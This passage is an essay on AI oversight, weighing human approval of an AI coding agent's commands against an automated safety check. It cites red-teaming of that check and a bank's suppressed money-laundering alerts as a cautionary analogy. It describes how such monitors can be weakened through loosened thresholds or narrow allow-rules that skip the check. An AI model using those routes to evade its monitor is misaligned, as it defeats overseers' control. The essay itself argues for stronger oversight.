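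When people have stopped reading what they approve, a company can try to restore their attention or hand the decision to software. The case for software is strong where reviewers do badly. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. A company also loses little real protection by removing a person who only approves predetermined decisions. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that such a person puts "a veneer of human oversight" on an essentially automated process.

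An automated check is also easier to test and improve. Detecting a small fall in the catch rate takes hundreds of planted tests, which a program could perhaps finish in an afternoon but a team of reviewers would need many months for. Anthropic had Apollo Research attack its check with invented cases and then strengthened it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, probably a faster improvement than a training course could produce in thousands of tired developers.

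The software can also enforce some limits more firmly than a person would. Anthropic's check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. A developer who wants to take a prohibited action anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Either override is much more deliberate than clicking "allow", and a company can look for it in the logs.

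The argument against automation is that erosion may move to the people who set the check's thresholds and allow-lists. A change to a shared threshold affects everyone, whereas a careless developer endangers only one project. If somebody loosened a check so that it stopped 80% of dangerous commands instead of 89%, the number getting through would nearly double, from 11 in 100 to 20. No approval log would show the change, because no developer would have made a decision. Developers can also still weaken the check themselves, since a command that matches a narrow allow-rule skips it even in auto mode.

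This happened at U.S. Bank, which used software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, describes how the bank capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most. It kept the caps because they let it hire fewer investigators. An employee noted that the number of alerts staff worked on increasingly depended on "staffing levels". U.S. Bank's parent company accepted this account of the caps in a settlement with the Department of Justice.

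The bank had a good way to detect the problem. From 2007 its investigators examined samples of transactions that fell just below the alert limits. In November 2011 they reported that about half of those reviewed over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report, the form a bank files to tell the government about a possible crime. The bank left the caps in place and stopped the tests in April 2012. A later review of limited periods found that suppressed alerts had kept the bank from reporting over $318 million in suspicious transactions.

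In 2010, a regulator recommended that the bank get an independent check of the software, but the bank kept relying on validations by the employee who managed the system. When a new head of anti-money-laundering raised concerns about another gap in monitoring, the chief compliance officer dismissed them and reprimanded the new head for putting them in an email. The chief compliance officer also removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. By then this was worse than erosion, because people were knowingly hiding the problem. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

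Automation can also leave the remaining human reviewers worse prepared. Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. These sessions need careful review, but developers who rarely see an approval prompt will be out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues would rather support human reviewers, for example by having them practise without AI and by grouping related actions into one review. They also reject the idea that better-behaved AI will soon make human oversight unnecessary. Manheim and Homewood add that automated limits need clear definitions of what the system may do, and can fail when the system's circumstances change.

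On balance, automating routine approvals makes sense where planted tests show that the software does better than human reviewers, as long as people still make the rare decisions that could cause serious harm. The software's thresholds and allow-lists then become controls themselves, so they need a dated baseline, and someone who doesn't pay for the extra reviewers that stricter settings require should approve any loosening.

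The company should also keep examining actions that the check barely allowed. If half of them were dangerous, as with the transactions at U.S. Bank, a random sample of 10 would miss the problem only about once in 1,000 tries. Testing so few actions takes little work, even every week, so who has the power to cancel the test matters more than the effort of running it.
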